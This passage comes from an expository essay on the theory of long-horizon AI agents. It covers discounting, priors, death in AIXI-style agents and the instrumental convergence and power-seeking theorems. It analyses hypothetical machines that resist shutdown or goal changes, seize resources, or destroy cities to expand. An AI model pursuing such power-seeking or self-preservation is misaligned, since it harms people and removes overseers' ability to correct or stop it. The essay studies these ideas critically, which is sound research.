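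Inconsistent agents can do very badly. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent that looks only two steps ahead keeps passing up its present reward for a slightly larger one and never collects anything, much like the machine that always plans to spend its money tomorrow. They add that programs playing chess and similar games also look a fixed number of moves ahead but seldom have this problem, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting.

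The length of an agent's horizon is therefore not enough to predict what it does. In 2003 Hutter suggested that an agent could look ahead a distance proportional to its age, and he expected this to give qualitatively the same behaviour as power-law discounting. The two behave differently in the example with the reward of (k−1)/k. An agent that at age k counts everything up to step 2k equally plans at step 10 to act at step 20, then at step 11 to act at step 22, and keeps postponing, so it never acts. An agent with quadratic discounting also has an effective horizon of k, but it acts at step 2, where the weighted reward is 0.083, compared with 0.056 at step 3. It acts this early because it is young. If the same offer started when the agent was a million steps old, it would wait about 700 steps.

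### When discounted and average reward agree

The main theorem of *General Discounting versus Average Reward* concerns a single stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … and two ways to score it. One is the average reward U, the limit of (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows. The other is the discounted value at age k,

Vₖ = (γₖrₖ + γₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + …) / (γₖ + γₖ₊₁ + …)

where γₖ is now the weight of step k, under any of a wide class of discounts. The theorem requires that the rewards stay within fixed bounds, that the weights are positive, never increase from one step to the next and have a finite sum, and that both U and the limit of Vₖ as k grows exist. The two limits are then equal, whatever environment produced the rewards.

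The limits of the average and the discounted value don't always exist. For the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … the average tends to 1/2, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted value alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47 forever. If the stream has a single 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average still tends to 1/2. An agent with a constant γ values its future at almost 1 when a long run of 1s begins and almost 0 when a long run of 0s begins. Under quadratic discounting, the value settles on 1/2 because the horizon grows faster than the runs. When each run is twice as long as the last, the average keeps moving between 1/3 and 2/3, but the value under near-harmonic discounting settles on 1/2. Hutter shows that power-law discounts are the boundary case, where each limit exists if the other does. Universal discounting falls outside the theorem because its weights rise again at dates with short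 descriptions.

The theorem means that as a single agent ages, the choice of discount matters less and less to how it scores a settled stream. But a finite delay changes neither limit, just as it didn't change average reward in the workshop. In the single-reward example, both limits are 0 whether the agent acts at step 2, at step 317 or never, so the theorem doesn't determine what an agent with a long horizon does at first.

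The theorem also doesn't compare agents with different rewards. The clip machine and the staple machine in the hallway get different reward streams from the same door, and the theorem applies to each stream separately. The two machines still take different doors no matter how long their horizons grow.

Hutter also wanted horizons to grow because this helps an agent learn. A gambler with a constant γ who is choosing between two slot machines may settle on the worse one for good, because any loss from trying the other comes now, while most of the benefit comes later and is heavily discounted. With quadratic discounting, experiments stay worthwhile. If the environment is an ergodic decision process, roughly one where no mistake is permanent, such an agent eventually does as well as one that knew the environment from the start. This gives both the clip machine and the staple machine a reason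 to gather information, but each would use it to pursue its own rewards. Hutter also pointed out that the real world isn't ergodic, since some harms, such as losing an arm, are permanent.

### Four or a thousand

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in a running program. AIμ is a version of AIXI that knows its environment from the start, so differences between runs could not come from learning. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a chain that gave no reward until the sixth step, when it gave 1,000. Taking the 4 sent the agent back to the start of the chain. Over 200 steps, always following the chain earned 33,000, compared with 792 for always taking the small reward.

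The program estimated the value of its options by simulating possible futures. It used 10,000 simulations with a search horizon of 10 steps for geometric and hyperbolic discounting, and 100,000 with a horizon of 7 steps for power-law discounting. With geometric discounting, the agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or lower, always followed the chain when γ was 0.6 or higher, and wavered between the two at 0.5.

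With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then follow the chain. It never started on the chain, and all 200 of its actions broke the plan it had made one step earlier. Lamont and colleagues call this eternal procrastination. The power-law agent, whose weights fell as t^(−1.01), took the small reward for about 100 steps, then followed the chain some of the time, and finally all the time. It earned 15,412 and never broke its plans.

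These runs match the theory only in outline. The paper reports that agents with larger κ were more farsighted, but a larger κ means less patience, both by the paper's own formula and according to Lattimore and Hutter. In one place it lists κ = 1.8 among the values at which the agent never planned to leave the small reward. Exact calculations from the formulas give different results for all three discounts. The geometric agent should switch at γ ≈ 0.36. At κ = 1.8, starting on the chain at once is worth 1,000/10 = 100, while taking 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/11.8, or about 89, so the hyperbolic agent should not procrastinate; it should do so only when κ is above about 8. The power-law agent should follow the chain from the first step, where the 1,000 is worth about 164 and six small rewards together are worth about 10.

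The approximate search may explain part of this gap, and the code may not match the printed formulas. Either way, the experiments show that a planning program can postpone forever or become farsighted late in its run, but they are weak evidence about which discount causes which behaviour. All the agents had the same reward function and knowledge of the environment, but their total rewards differed by a factor of more than 40.

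### What the agent believes at the start

Two agents with the same horizon and the same rewards may still behave differently because of their priors, the weights they give to possible environments before they have seen anything. AIXI's prior depends on program length, which depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. This hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts.

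Leike and Hutter's first construction is for an agent that lives for m steps and has two possible actions. They design a language in which every program begins with a key of m random bits, which scrambles the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. All keys have the same weight, so every sequence of actions leads to the same expected rewards, and every policy is optimal. The agent's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this language is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than m bits, and the result fails if the agent's lifetime increases but the language stays the same.

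Their second construction, the dogmatic prior, works for any policy that a computer can carry out. It gives a very high weight to environments in which all reward stops forever once the agent departs from that policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy brings 0.3 per step, and the agent is 99% sure that departing would end all reward permanently. The expected reward from departing is then at most 0.01 per step, so the agent stays with the policy. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the agent expects the loss of reward to last just as long. The agent never finds out that it is wrong, because it could only do so by departing from the policy.

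A dogmatic clip machine might therefore stay in its small workshop forever, even with γ = 0.999999. Identical behaviour also doesn't have to come from long horizons. If a policy produces some clips and some staples, a clip machine and a staple machine with suitable dogmatic priors will both follow it forever. Almost any policy can be shared this way, and sharing a whole policy is the strongest sense of "alike". Leike and Hutter note that agents can escape such traps if their designers add extra exploration, but AIXI doesn't explore enough on its own.

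### What death is worth

Most arguments that patient agents will protect themselves assume that an agent loses something when it dies. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that for agents like AIXI, whether death is a loss depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. The probabilities these agents assign to their possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the probability of death, after which there are no more observations. They prove that death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0.

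AIμ, which knows its environment, avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death if all rewards are zero or more and some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain immediate death whenever it can. For example, a machine might earn 1 on days when it makes a clip and 0.2 on other days. Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change the ranking of lives of the same length, so an observer who saw only those lives would think the goal hadn't changed. But each day alive now earns −1 or −1.8, while death earns 0, so the machine would choose to die as soon as it could.

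An agent with negative rewards has more to gain from ending its life when its horizon is longer. With rewards of −1 a day, staying alive is worth −10 at γ = 0.9 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this incentive as a safety device, since such an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They also warn that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous. Designers can avoid the effect by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

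The theorems about avoiding and seeking death don't carry over directly to AIXI, which has to learn how dangerous its environment is and can only learn from histories in which it survived. Suppose it is comparing a world with a 10% daily risk of death to an otherwise identical safe one. After it survives 20 days, the odds it gives the dangerous world will have fallen to 12% of what they were, even if that world is the real one. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk on the path it takes falls towards zero. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it if it has always stayed away from the edge, but it will see less and less reason to guard against a risk it has run for a long time.

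### Plans that no algorithm can find

Two agents that agree on the horizon, the rewards, the prior and the value of death still have to work out what to do. In a finite decision process where the agent always sees its current state, a computer can find a Blackwell optimal policy. But if the agent sees the state only in part, and the horizon is infinite or has no limit fixed in advance, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan does better than a given threshold. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) prove this for discounted, undiscounted and average reward in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. The problem is solvable with a fixed finite horizon, but *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) lists it as NP-complete when the agent observes nothing and PSPACE-complete when it observes something, so all known methods can take exponentially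 long in the worst case.

With discounting, an agent can get very close to the best value with a finite plan, because two plans that agree for the first n steps can differ in value only by what comes later. At γ = 0.99, everything after step 1,000 carries 0.004% of the total weight. At γ = 0.9999, the agent has to look 100,000 steps ahead to get equally close, and the number of plans to compare grows exponentially with that distance. Average reward has no such cut-off, because no finite number of steps carries any of the weight.

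Real agents with long horizons therefore have to use approximations, such as the sampled futures in the 2017 experiments. Two agents with the same goal may act differently because they use different approximations. Even someone who knew their goal, prior and discount exactly would also need to know how they search to predict their actions.

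## 2007–2011: The claim that every long-term goal leads to one path

Economists and Hutter studied planners whose goals they specified. Between 2007 and 2011, people who discussed advanced AI on blogs and forums asked what one could predict about a machine without knowing its goal. Many agreed that most goals require similar means. Some went further and treated these means as values in their own right, or as a single path that every patient machine would follow.

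### Drives, values and goal system zero

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2007 and 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged and acquire resources. Even a robot built only to play chess would have these "basic AI drives", because more computers would help it win more games and being switched off would stop it from winning any. It would also resist being changed to prefer draughts, since it would then win fewer chess games.

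Omohundro's drives are means to an agent's goals. He described them as tendencies that will be present unless a designer counteracts them, so his thesis allows for exceptions. It also doesn't imply that a chess robot and a share-trading program will ever do the same thing at the same time.

Richard Hollerith, who took part in the same discussions, proposed similar activities as a final goal. Under his "goal system zero", a machine makes the process that carries out its goals more secure and improves that process's model of reality. He expected the first task to require vast computing power and machines that leave Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light, and the second to require mostly physics and cosmology. The machine would pursue these tasks indefinitely, without using the results for a further goal such as making paperclips or making people happy.

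In 2008 the blogger Roko proposed that we find out what a large majority of agents would do for instrumental reasons, and then value those things for their own sake. He called them "universal instrumental values" and thought they were more objective than a list of things humans happen to like, such as health, knowledge and happiness.

### No button that every mind would press

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then blogging about rationality and ethics, replied in the same year that no action suits every possible mind. For any button, there is a possible mind whose only goal is that nobody presses it. Like the machine that protects the meadow, such a mind is an exception to any claim about all goals. Yudkowsky accepted that, with some way of weighting possible minds, one could still find buttons that most of them would press, such as one that gives the mind free energy.

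He also objected that a means does not become valuable in itself because many agents share it. Almost every agent finds travel useful, but an agent that valued travel for its own sake would fly starships around with no destination. Suppose the clip machine gets one point per clip, and a trip lets it make 100 clips. If someone adds a bonus of 10 points for each trip, the machine counts part of the trip's benefit twice. It will then prefer twelve pointless trips, worth 120 points, to the one useful trip, worth 110.

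Roko later conceded that the criticism was largely correct. Being impressed by universality is itself a preference, and another agent can lack it without making a mistake. His concession did not affect Omohundro's thesis about means.

Carl Shulman, another participant, asked what happens when agents with opposed goals share a world. If one agent wants more pleasure and another wants more suffering, each wants power to go to agents that share its goal. Either may prefer that all agents together have less power, if that helps its side. Roko answered that he had meant agents considered in isolation.

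That answer protects the claim that each agent wants power for itself, but it makes the claim less useful for predicting behaviour. Suppose there is one iron mine, and the clip machine and the staple machine each plan to get it for themselves. An observer can describe both plans as "get the mine", yet each machine will spend its time stopping the other. Some participants added that destroying all rivals would then also count as a universal means. Others replied that this looks attractive only if one ignores its drawbacks.

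### How the claim appeared

The first version of the one-path claim appeared on LessWrong in *Dreams of AIXI* (2010). The post starts from Hutter's ideal agent, which makes predictions by running every program that fits its observations. It assumes that intelligence and computing power will keep growing exponentially for the foreseeable future, and concludes that any sufficiently powerful intelligence will simulate whole universes, whatever its goals. One reader objected that our universe has limited matter and time, and that the memory needed just to list all programs of length n grows exponentially with n.

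The argument has another gap that unlimited computing power wouldn't close, which is that agents that think by the same method can act differently. In the hallway with two doors, the clip machine and the staple machine could run identical simulations of what lies behind each door, and they would still take different doors.

The version with an infinite planning horizon came a few months later, in a comment on *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis”* (2011), a LessWrong summary of the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 paper on machines that greatly exceed human intelligence. The idea dates from 2010, but its best-known wording is in this comment, apparently posted on 1 February 2011. The commenter mentions their first post on the site, which is apparently *Dreams of AIXI*. A reader of that post calls its author Jacob, very probably Jacob Cannell, who is known for later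 arguing that an AI could serve people's long-term goals by keeping their options open.

The thread had begun as a discussion of final values. One participant suspected that even a paperclip maximiser might converge on a universal morality if it could reflect well enough, and another asked how this would help it produce paperclips. Someone then brought up Hollerith's and Roko's ideas, on the grounds that agents serious about their long-term goals would take control of a lot of space and resources before doing much else. Another reply pointed out that this is a claim about means and doesn't show that final goals converge.

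The commenter claimed that all superintelligences with infinite planning horizons become "behaviorally indistinguishable". Another participant asked why this should hold for all long-term value systems, including flawed and simplistic ones, rather than only a very small subset. The commenter replied that if your planning horizon extends to infinity, you will "devote all of your resources towards ...", whatever your long-term goal. Paperclips, human happiness and more abstract goals would all lead to an identical outcome for the foreseeable future.

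The other participant replied that this still left a large range of possible outcomes, many of them undesirable. The commenter insisted that there is "a single convergent optimal path" for any goal combined with an infinite horizon, and added that whether humans would like that path was a more important and more complex matter.

### The argument in steps

The thread contains assertions and an analogy but no worked-out argument. To reach its conclusion, the claim needs something like these steps:

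1. The agent has a fixed final goal and gives distant results as much weight as near ones.
2. Whatever the goal is, an agent with more intelligence can achieve more of it later.
3. Resources invested in intelligence grow fast enough, and for long enough, to make up for every delay in pursuing the goal.
4. Nothing that the goal values is lost for good during the delay.
5. Therefore agents with any final goal will first put everything into intelligence. **(Same means)**
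6. There is exactly one best way to increase intelligence, and it is the same for every goal.
7. Therefore all such agents act identically for as long as the growth continues. **(Same opening, or same policy if the growth never ends)**

The argument that agents who share the same means will also behave alike depends entirely on the assumption that there is one best way to grow. Without that assumption, one machine could buy faster chips while another writes better programs, even though both devote all their resources to becoming more intelligent.

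The people who expected convergence disagreed about what the path would be. Hollerith imagined machines leaving Earth in all directions. The commenter predicted a "local computational singularity". Someone replying under *Dreams of AIXI*, apparently its author, called computers on a cosmic scale unrealistic and argued that smaller computers are more efficient because signals can't travel faster than light. A superintelligence might know which of them was right, but humans can't use the claim to predict much if they can't tell whether the machines would spread through space or stay compact.

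Knowing the best way to grow might not be enough either, because the best way can depend on the goal. A clip machine benefits most from research on metals, and a happiness machine from research on brains. Perhaps both would start with research that improves all later research. The claim then holds only if such general research is worth more than any specialised research for a very long time.

The requirement of a fixed goal conflicts with the commenter's own views. In the same thread, the commenter doubted that humans have fixed final values and wanted AI systems whose values would keep developing with their knowledge. Suppose the clip machine's values develop in a way that gives it a 1% chance each year of no longer caring about clips. After a century of growth, the chance that it still wants to make any is about 37%. For its present goal, this is equivalent to a 1% yearly risk of breaking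 down, so the machine has reason to make clips sooner. It can plan confidently for the distant future only if it keeps its goal unchanged, as Omohundro expected.

Intelligence also doesn't help with some goals, such as a machine's goal of staying exactly as simple as it is now. The other participant had asked about these "flawed and simplistic" value systems, but the answer didn't address them.

Even when growth helps, investing "all of your resources" in it is often too much. A machine with logarithmic utility keeps making a few paperclips at every step, and Radner's turnpike theorem applies only to planners who don't care what happens before the end.

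### What a patient machine would sacrifice

The assumption that nothing valuable is lost in the meantime is harder to attack than it looks, because even a machine that values human happiness might clear cities to make room for computers.

Suppose the machine's resources would grow by 5% a year if it took over all inhabited land and by 4.9% if it left people alone. The faster plan would give it 2.6 times as many resources after 1,000 years, and more than 13,000 times as many after 10,000 years. If the machine wants as much happiness as possible, doesn't care whose it is and values future happiness as much as present happiness, it chooses the faster plan, as long as it eventually creates enough happy people. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would choose the same plan. But if the machine's goal is the happiness of the people alive today, no later gain makes up for killing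 them, so it follows the slower plan from the first day.

The two happiness machines differ in whether anything can replace what they value. A very long horizon makes agents with different goals behave more alike when later gains can compensate for any present loss. Phil Goetz, another LessWrong contributor, pointed out the danger in this in *Rationalists don't care about the future* (2011). He noted that a machine that ignores the distant future might fail to expand into space, but it wouldn't kill 90% of the people on Earth because they posed a threat during a risky transition.

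### The chess analogy

The commenter supported the idea of a single best path with a modified game of chess or go. The winner may arrange all the pieces, including those captured during the game, in any pattern on the board. One AI's goal is to make a smiley face, and another's is to make some other pattern. The commenter argued that at the limits of intelligence both play optimally, and nobody can tell them apart until one has won and starts to arrange the pieces.

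The AIs play alike largely because of the game's rules. Captured pieces come back, so it doesn't matter what a player sacrifices. If captured pieces stayed off the board, an AI that needed sixteen pieces for its face would avoid exchanges that an AI with a simpler pattern would welcome. The goals also concern only the final arrangement. An AI that wanted a short game, or wanted its opponent to enjoy it, might choose different moves from the start.

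There can also be more than one optimal way to play. A player with a king and a queen against a lone king can usually win in many ways, and an AI that cares only about the final pattern has no reason to prefer one of them. Two such AIs could therefore play different moves without either making a mistake. An observer still couldn't infer their goals from the moves, so the analogy gives more support to the claim that behaviour hides the goal than to the claim that every goal leads to one path.

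Finally, a game of chess ends, and the winner then makes the smiley face. An AI with an infinite horizon and growth that never stops doesn't reach such a moment, so it has the same problem as the machine that can always gain by investing for one more step. In a later LessWrong discussion of discounting, one reader asked when a maximiser without time preferences would stop preparing and consume something. None of the replies derived a date from the goal alone. One suggested that the risk of dying should decide how much to enjoy now, which reintroduces discounting.

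### Goals with an end date

A defender of Omohundro's thesis gave the example of an AI whose goal requires it to switch itself off in 2100, so it won't expand indefinitely. The defender didn't see this as a counterexample, because the thesis only describes the drives an AI will have if its designers do nothing to prevent them. Some drives seemed harder to prevent than others. For instance, it is difficult to write a goal that lets people switch the machine off without also giving the machine a reason to switch itself off.

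The one-path claim doesn't apply to a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible by 2100, because its horizon is finite. Its early behaviour may still look the same as that of a machine with no deadline, because it should also invest first and spend at the end. An observer who sees it investing in 2050 can't tell whether it has a deadline.

### The dispute over discount rates

Designers could also give the machine a discount rate. One participant in the Chalmers thread suggested this to stop an AI from seizing resources, although it would make the AI less likely to achieve its long-term goal. Others had been arguing since 2008 about whether a rational agent should discount at all.

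Yudkowsky accepted practical reasons to prefer earlier benefits, such as interest or the risk of a catastrophe, but he rejected discounting as a basic preference and compared it to discrimination. At a discount rate of 5% a year, saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century from now. If the same rate applied to the past, one person in 1600 would count for as much as 1.2 billion people in 2008.

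He also criticised designers who wanted an AI to ignore everything after 1,000 years. Such an AI would accept a plan that makes the galaxy explode in year 1,001. One reader replied that people in year 1,000 wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode, so an AI that served their wishes would prevent it. This reply works if the AI's goal includes what people want for the future, but a machine that only counts paperclips up to year 1,000 would have no reason to prevent the explosion.

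Shulman argued that an AI with a 5% discount rate would have an almost unlimited incentive to attempt time travel, because results in the distant past would carry enormous weight. Another reader answered that an AI without discounting has a similar incentive to look for a way out of a universe that is slowly running down. In both cases a tiny chance of a huge gain dominates the plan, so discounting only changes which long shot the AI pursues.

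Goetz took exponential discounting as the standard assumption about rational agents and concluded that such agents don't care about the distant future. He based his discount rate on investments, which he assumed double in value every ten years. A reader pointed out that investment behaviour doesn't reveal whether people discount. Suppose one machine discounts at 7% a year, while another doesn't discount but can earn 7% on its money and wants to buy something much later. Both will refuse to give up $100 today for $105 next year. If the return on other investments falls to 1%, the machine that doesn't discount will accept the $105, while the other will still refuse. So until returns change, an observer may mistake a very patient machine for an impatient one.

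Yudkowsky and Goetz held that any other form of discounting makes an agent's preferences inconsistent over time. But another reader noted that preferences stay consistent if the discount weights are attached to fixed dates, which Lattimore and Hutter proved the same year.

### How far a discounting machine would expand

Goetz tested his conclusion by imagining a civilisation that spreads from the centre of the Milky Way at the speed of light. He treated the galaxy as a flat disc because it is thin compared with its width, so the number of stars reached after t years is at first about 120t². According to his post, if each star reached provides a constant stream of value, and value halves with every ten years of delay, the first ten years should contain 96.7% of all the value there will ever be.

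He had swapped the shares. A reader recalculated the integral and found that only 3.3% of the value falls in the first ten years. The corrected model still gives more weight to the near future than to the very distant future, but on a scale of decades. Half of the value comes after about year 39, and 1% after about year 121.

In open space, the volume within reach grows as t³, because a sphere that expands at constant speed has a radius proportional to t. If value is proportional to volume and the machine discounts at a rate ρ, year t contributes

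t³ e^(−ρt)

up to a constant. Its derivative is (3t² − ρt³)e^(−ρt), which is zero at t = 3/ρ. At 1% a year, the most important year is therefore 300 years away, and at 0.1% it is 3,000 years away.

| Discount rate ρ | Year that contributes most | Half of the total value by year | 99% of the total value by year | Longest delay worth accepting for 2% faster ships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.9% (halves in 10 years) | 43 | 53 | 145 | 10 months |
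| 1% | 300 | 367 | 1,005 | 5.9 years |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,670 | 10,050 | 59 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 36,700 | 100,500 | 594 years |

A machine that discounts the future at 1% a year still has a strong reason to expand, because year 300 contributes more than a million times as much value as year 1, even after discounting. But it has almost no reason to care what happens after the first thousand years, including whether its ships ever reach the far side of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across.

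More patience makes expansion much more attractive. The total value of expanding is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, and the value of staying at home with a fixed amount of space is proportional to 1/ρ. When the discount rate ρ falls from 1% to 0.1%, expanding becomes 10,000 times more valuable and staying at home only ten times more valuable, so the relative advantage of expanding grows by a factor of 1,000. This supports part of the one-path claim for any goal that benefits in proportion to the space available.

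The last column of the table shows how patience affects the first moves. Ships that are 2% faster reach 6.1% more volume by any given time after launch. Waiting d years for them multiplies the total by e^(−ρd), so the wait is worthwhile if d is below 0.059/ρ. The value of a cubic light-year cancels out, so a clip machine and a staple machine with the same discount rate and technology should do research for the same number of years before they launch. A machine with a different discount rate may leave much earlier, even if it has the same goal. As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable delay for even a slight improvement grows without limit, much as Hutter's immortal agents put off their reward forever.

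The t³ formula is a simplification, because the Milky Way's disc is only about a thousand light-years thick. After several centuries, a machine that started on Earth would run out of stars above and below it, and its gains would grow more like t², as in Goetz's model. The peak then moves from 3/ρ towards 2/ρ, or from year 3,000 towards year 2,000 for the machine that discounts at 0.1%.

Goetz also assumed that a machine discounts the future according to the time it experiences. If it thinks 100 times as fast as a human, ten calendar years feel like a thousand, and its discount rate per calendar year is 100 times higher. In his flat galaxy, the peak moves from year 29 to day 105. Thinking faster would then make a machine less interested in expansion, the opposite of what the one-path claim predicts. One reader pointed out that such a machine could have itself frozen while other machines colonised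 the galaxy, and so experience no delay.

All these peaks exist because exponential discounting eventually outweighs any growth that follows a fixed power of t. They disappear if the machine's resources can grow exponentially at a rate above ρ. Goetz added this exception after Shulman suggested that unknown physics might allow such growth, for example by creating new universes. Even a small chance of it is enough to remove the peaks. If a machine with ρ = 1% assigns a 1% probability to growing at 2% a year for ever, that possibility has infinite expected value and outweighs everything else the machine could do.

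One of the replies, apparently Shulman's, rejected this consequence. The writer cared about happy people in distant galaxies whether they lived five years from now or a billion, but that concern didn't grow without limit as their number increased. Two machines that don't discount the future can therefore choose differently. A machine with unlimited concern stakes everything on the 1% chance, while one whose concern has a ceiling may ignore it.

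## 2012–2026: From all goals to most goals

A single counterexample, such as a machine that wants to protect a meadow, refutes a claim about every long-term goal, so later writers argued instead that most goals give an agent reason to use some of the same means. From 2016, some of them proved theorems to support this view. The theorems also help to separate the effects of an agent's patience and of how many options it has, which the 2010 discussion had conflated.

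### Two theses instead of one path

In 2012 Bostrom combined two theses about superintelligent agents. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could want only to count grains of sand. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long.

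One participant in the Chalmers thread had suspected that a paperclip maximiser might arrive at a universal morality. If orthogonality is true, intelligence alone gives no reason to expect this, so any likeness between the paperclip maximiser and the happiness machine has to come from the means they use to pursue their goals.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is about those means. His list adds better technology but is otherwise much the same as Omohundro's, and he discusses exceptions almost as much as the rule. An agent may change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence of its own. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain.

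He expects an agent to value its own intelligence very highly in at least one special case, when its goals are nearly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the future as it likes. Even then, he doesn't claim that it would put all its resources into thinking better. He adds that we can predict that an agent will pursue these means, but not which actions it will take to do so. His account keeps the shared means from the 2010 claim, but not the idea that agents would take the same first actions.

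Bostrom is less cautious about resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it counted correctly, so it can use more resources to check again. If each check cuts the chance of an undetected mistake by 90%, from 1% to 0.1% to 0.01%, the benefit of another check soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero. The machine has no other use for the resources, so it keeps checking. A limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited resource use, unless the extra checks require the machine to give up something it cares about.

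Discounting the future doesn't guarantee that a machine will eventually stop expanding. A machine that discounts at 1% a year may care very little today about the distant future, but Bostrom points out that it would still have no reason to stop when that future arrives. Say a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and brings in 100 units fifty years later, which are worth about 61 at launch. If it launches in year 5,000, the resources spent and gained both shrink by the same factor when seen from today, so the probe is still worth sending. It isn't worth sending in any year if the discount rate is above about 9.2% a year, compounded continuously.

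### Taking what one can use

The first theorems dealt with resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model a universe made of n separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions are available there, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent chooses a plan that maximises

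U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

where sᵢ is the state of region i when the plan ends and Uᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state.

If Uᵢ is the same for every possible state, the agent is indifferent to region i. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that it will often take resources from the region anyway. They define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that eventually replaces the resources it uses and also produces something new, as solar panels do once they have generated as much energy as was used to make them. Suppose the agent can carry out a cheap lunch in region i without taking resources away from its other plans, and what it gains lets it do better elsewhere than it could without any outside resources. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from region i.

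The result still holds when the agent cares a little about region i, if its gain elsewhere is greater than Δ, the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

The paper's example is a universe of bits, each set to 0 or 1. An agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose region A contains 0, 0, 1, 1, and people live in region B, which also has four bits. One agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible in A, and another's is to have as many 0s as possible there. Neither goal involves B, and both agents start without energy. Each has to flip two bits in A, so each burns two bits in B. Although their goals are exactly opposed, both agents begin by burning a bit in B, and they differ later in which bits they flip in A.

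The other two bits in B may survive, because neither machine needs more energy. They might not survive if the machines had more bits to change. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the regions outside B contain at least as many 0s as B has bits, a machine whose goal is 1s everywhere outside B burns all of B, or all but one bit.

These results depend on several assumptions. More resources can only add to what the agent can do, and the agent knows exactly what its actions will lead to. It cares only about final states, like the planners in Radner's turnpike theorem, so neither a delay nor anything that happens to region B along the way counts against a plan. The agent is also outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that this makes it awkward to model an agent that protects or improves itself, so their theorems support the claim about resources much better than the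 claim about intelligence.

The bound Δ also shows how a longer horizon can change what a machine does. Suppose a machine would give up at most 1,000 paperclips to keep a city as it is, and dismantling the city would let it make one more clip a day. With a plan of 500 days it may leave the city alone, but with a plan of 2,000 days it won't, because a gain that grows every day eventually exceeds any fixed value the machine places on the city. If the machine instead values each day of the city's existence at two clips, the city is safe however long the plan is.

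### Two doors and four rooms

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what a given agent will do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead ask for how many goals a given action is the best one. The paper, which reached its published form in 2021, uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states.

Suppose a machine stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the right door leads to a corridor with one. Once the machine enters a room, it can never leave. Each room has a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, and what happens in the corridors doesn't count. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the left door is the better choice for three quarters of all goals.

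In the earlier hallway, each door led to a single room, one with a clip factory and the other with a staple factory, so the same method would give each door half of the goals. The preference for the left door comes from the number of rooms behind it, not from any particular goal.

The machines that go left choose the same door because the different rooms they want are all behind it. One third want the first room, one third the second and one third the last, so they separate as soon as the corridor divides. If the corridor were a thousand steps long, they would act identically for a thousand steps. How long they act alike depends on where the first fork is, and more patience doesn't change that.

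Shutdown works the same way. If a machine can end up in n+1 states and one of them is being switched off, then being switched off is the best outcome for 1/(n+1) of random goals. That is 10% of goals with nine alternatives and 0.1% with 999. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Running into a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while moving in other directions keeps thousands of possible futures open. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore favour staying alive, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

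But the calculation gives the same 1/(n+1) for every other end state, and the goals that give a robot reason to avoid shutdown have nothing else in common. A robot can pass through most places and leave again. As Turner and colleagues note, their result means that a robot probably won't stay in the centre of a room forever, not that it will avoid going there. But a robot can't leave shutdown, so if it wants to end up anywhere else, it has to avoid being switched off at all.

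### What "most goals" means

Random rewards are convenient, but nobody knows which distribution the goals of future machines will come from. To avoid assuming one, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the four rooms have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is behind the left door in 18 of them and behind the right door in 6. They say that "most" goals favour one action over another if, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements favour that action as favour the alternative.

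The proof pairs each goal that favours the right door with one that favours the left. A goal favours the right door when the single room there has the highest reward. Swapping that reward with the reward of one room on the left gives a goal that favours the left door. Different goals stay different after the swap, so at least as many goals favour left as favour right. This works whenever the options on one side include a copy of all the options on the other, once the states have been renamed.

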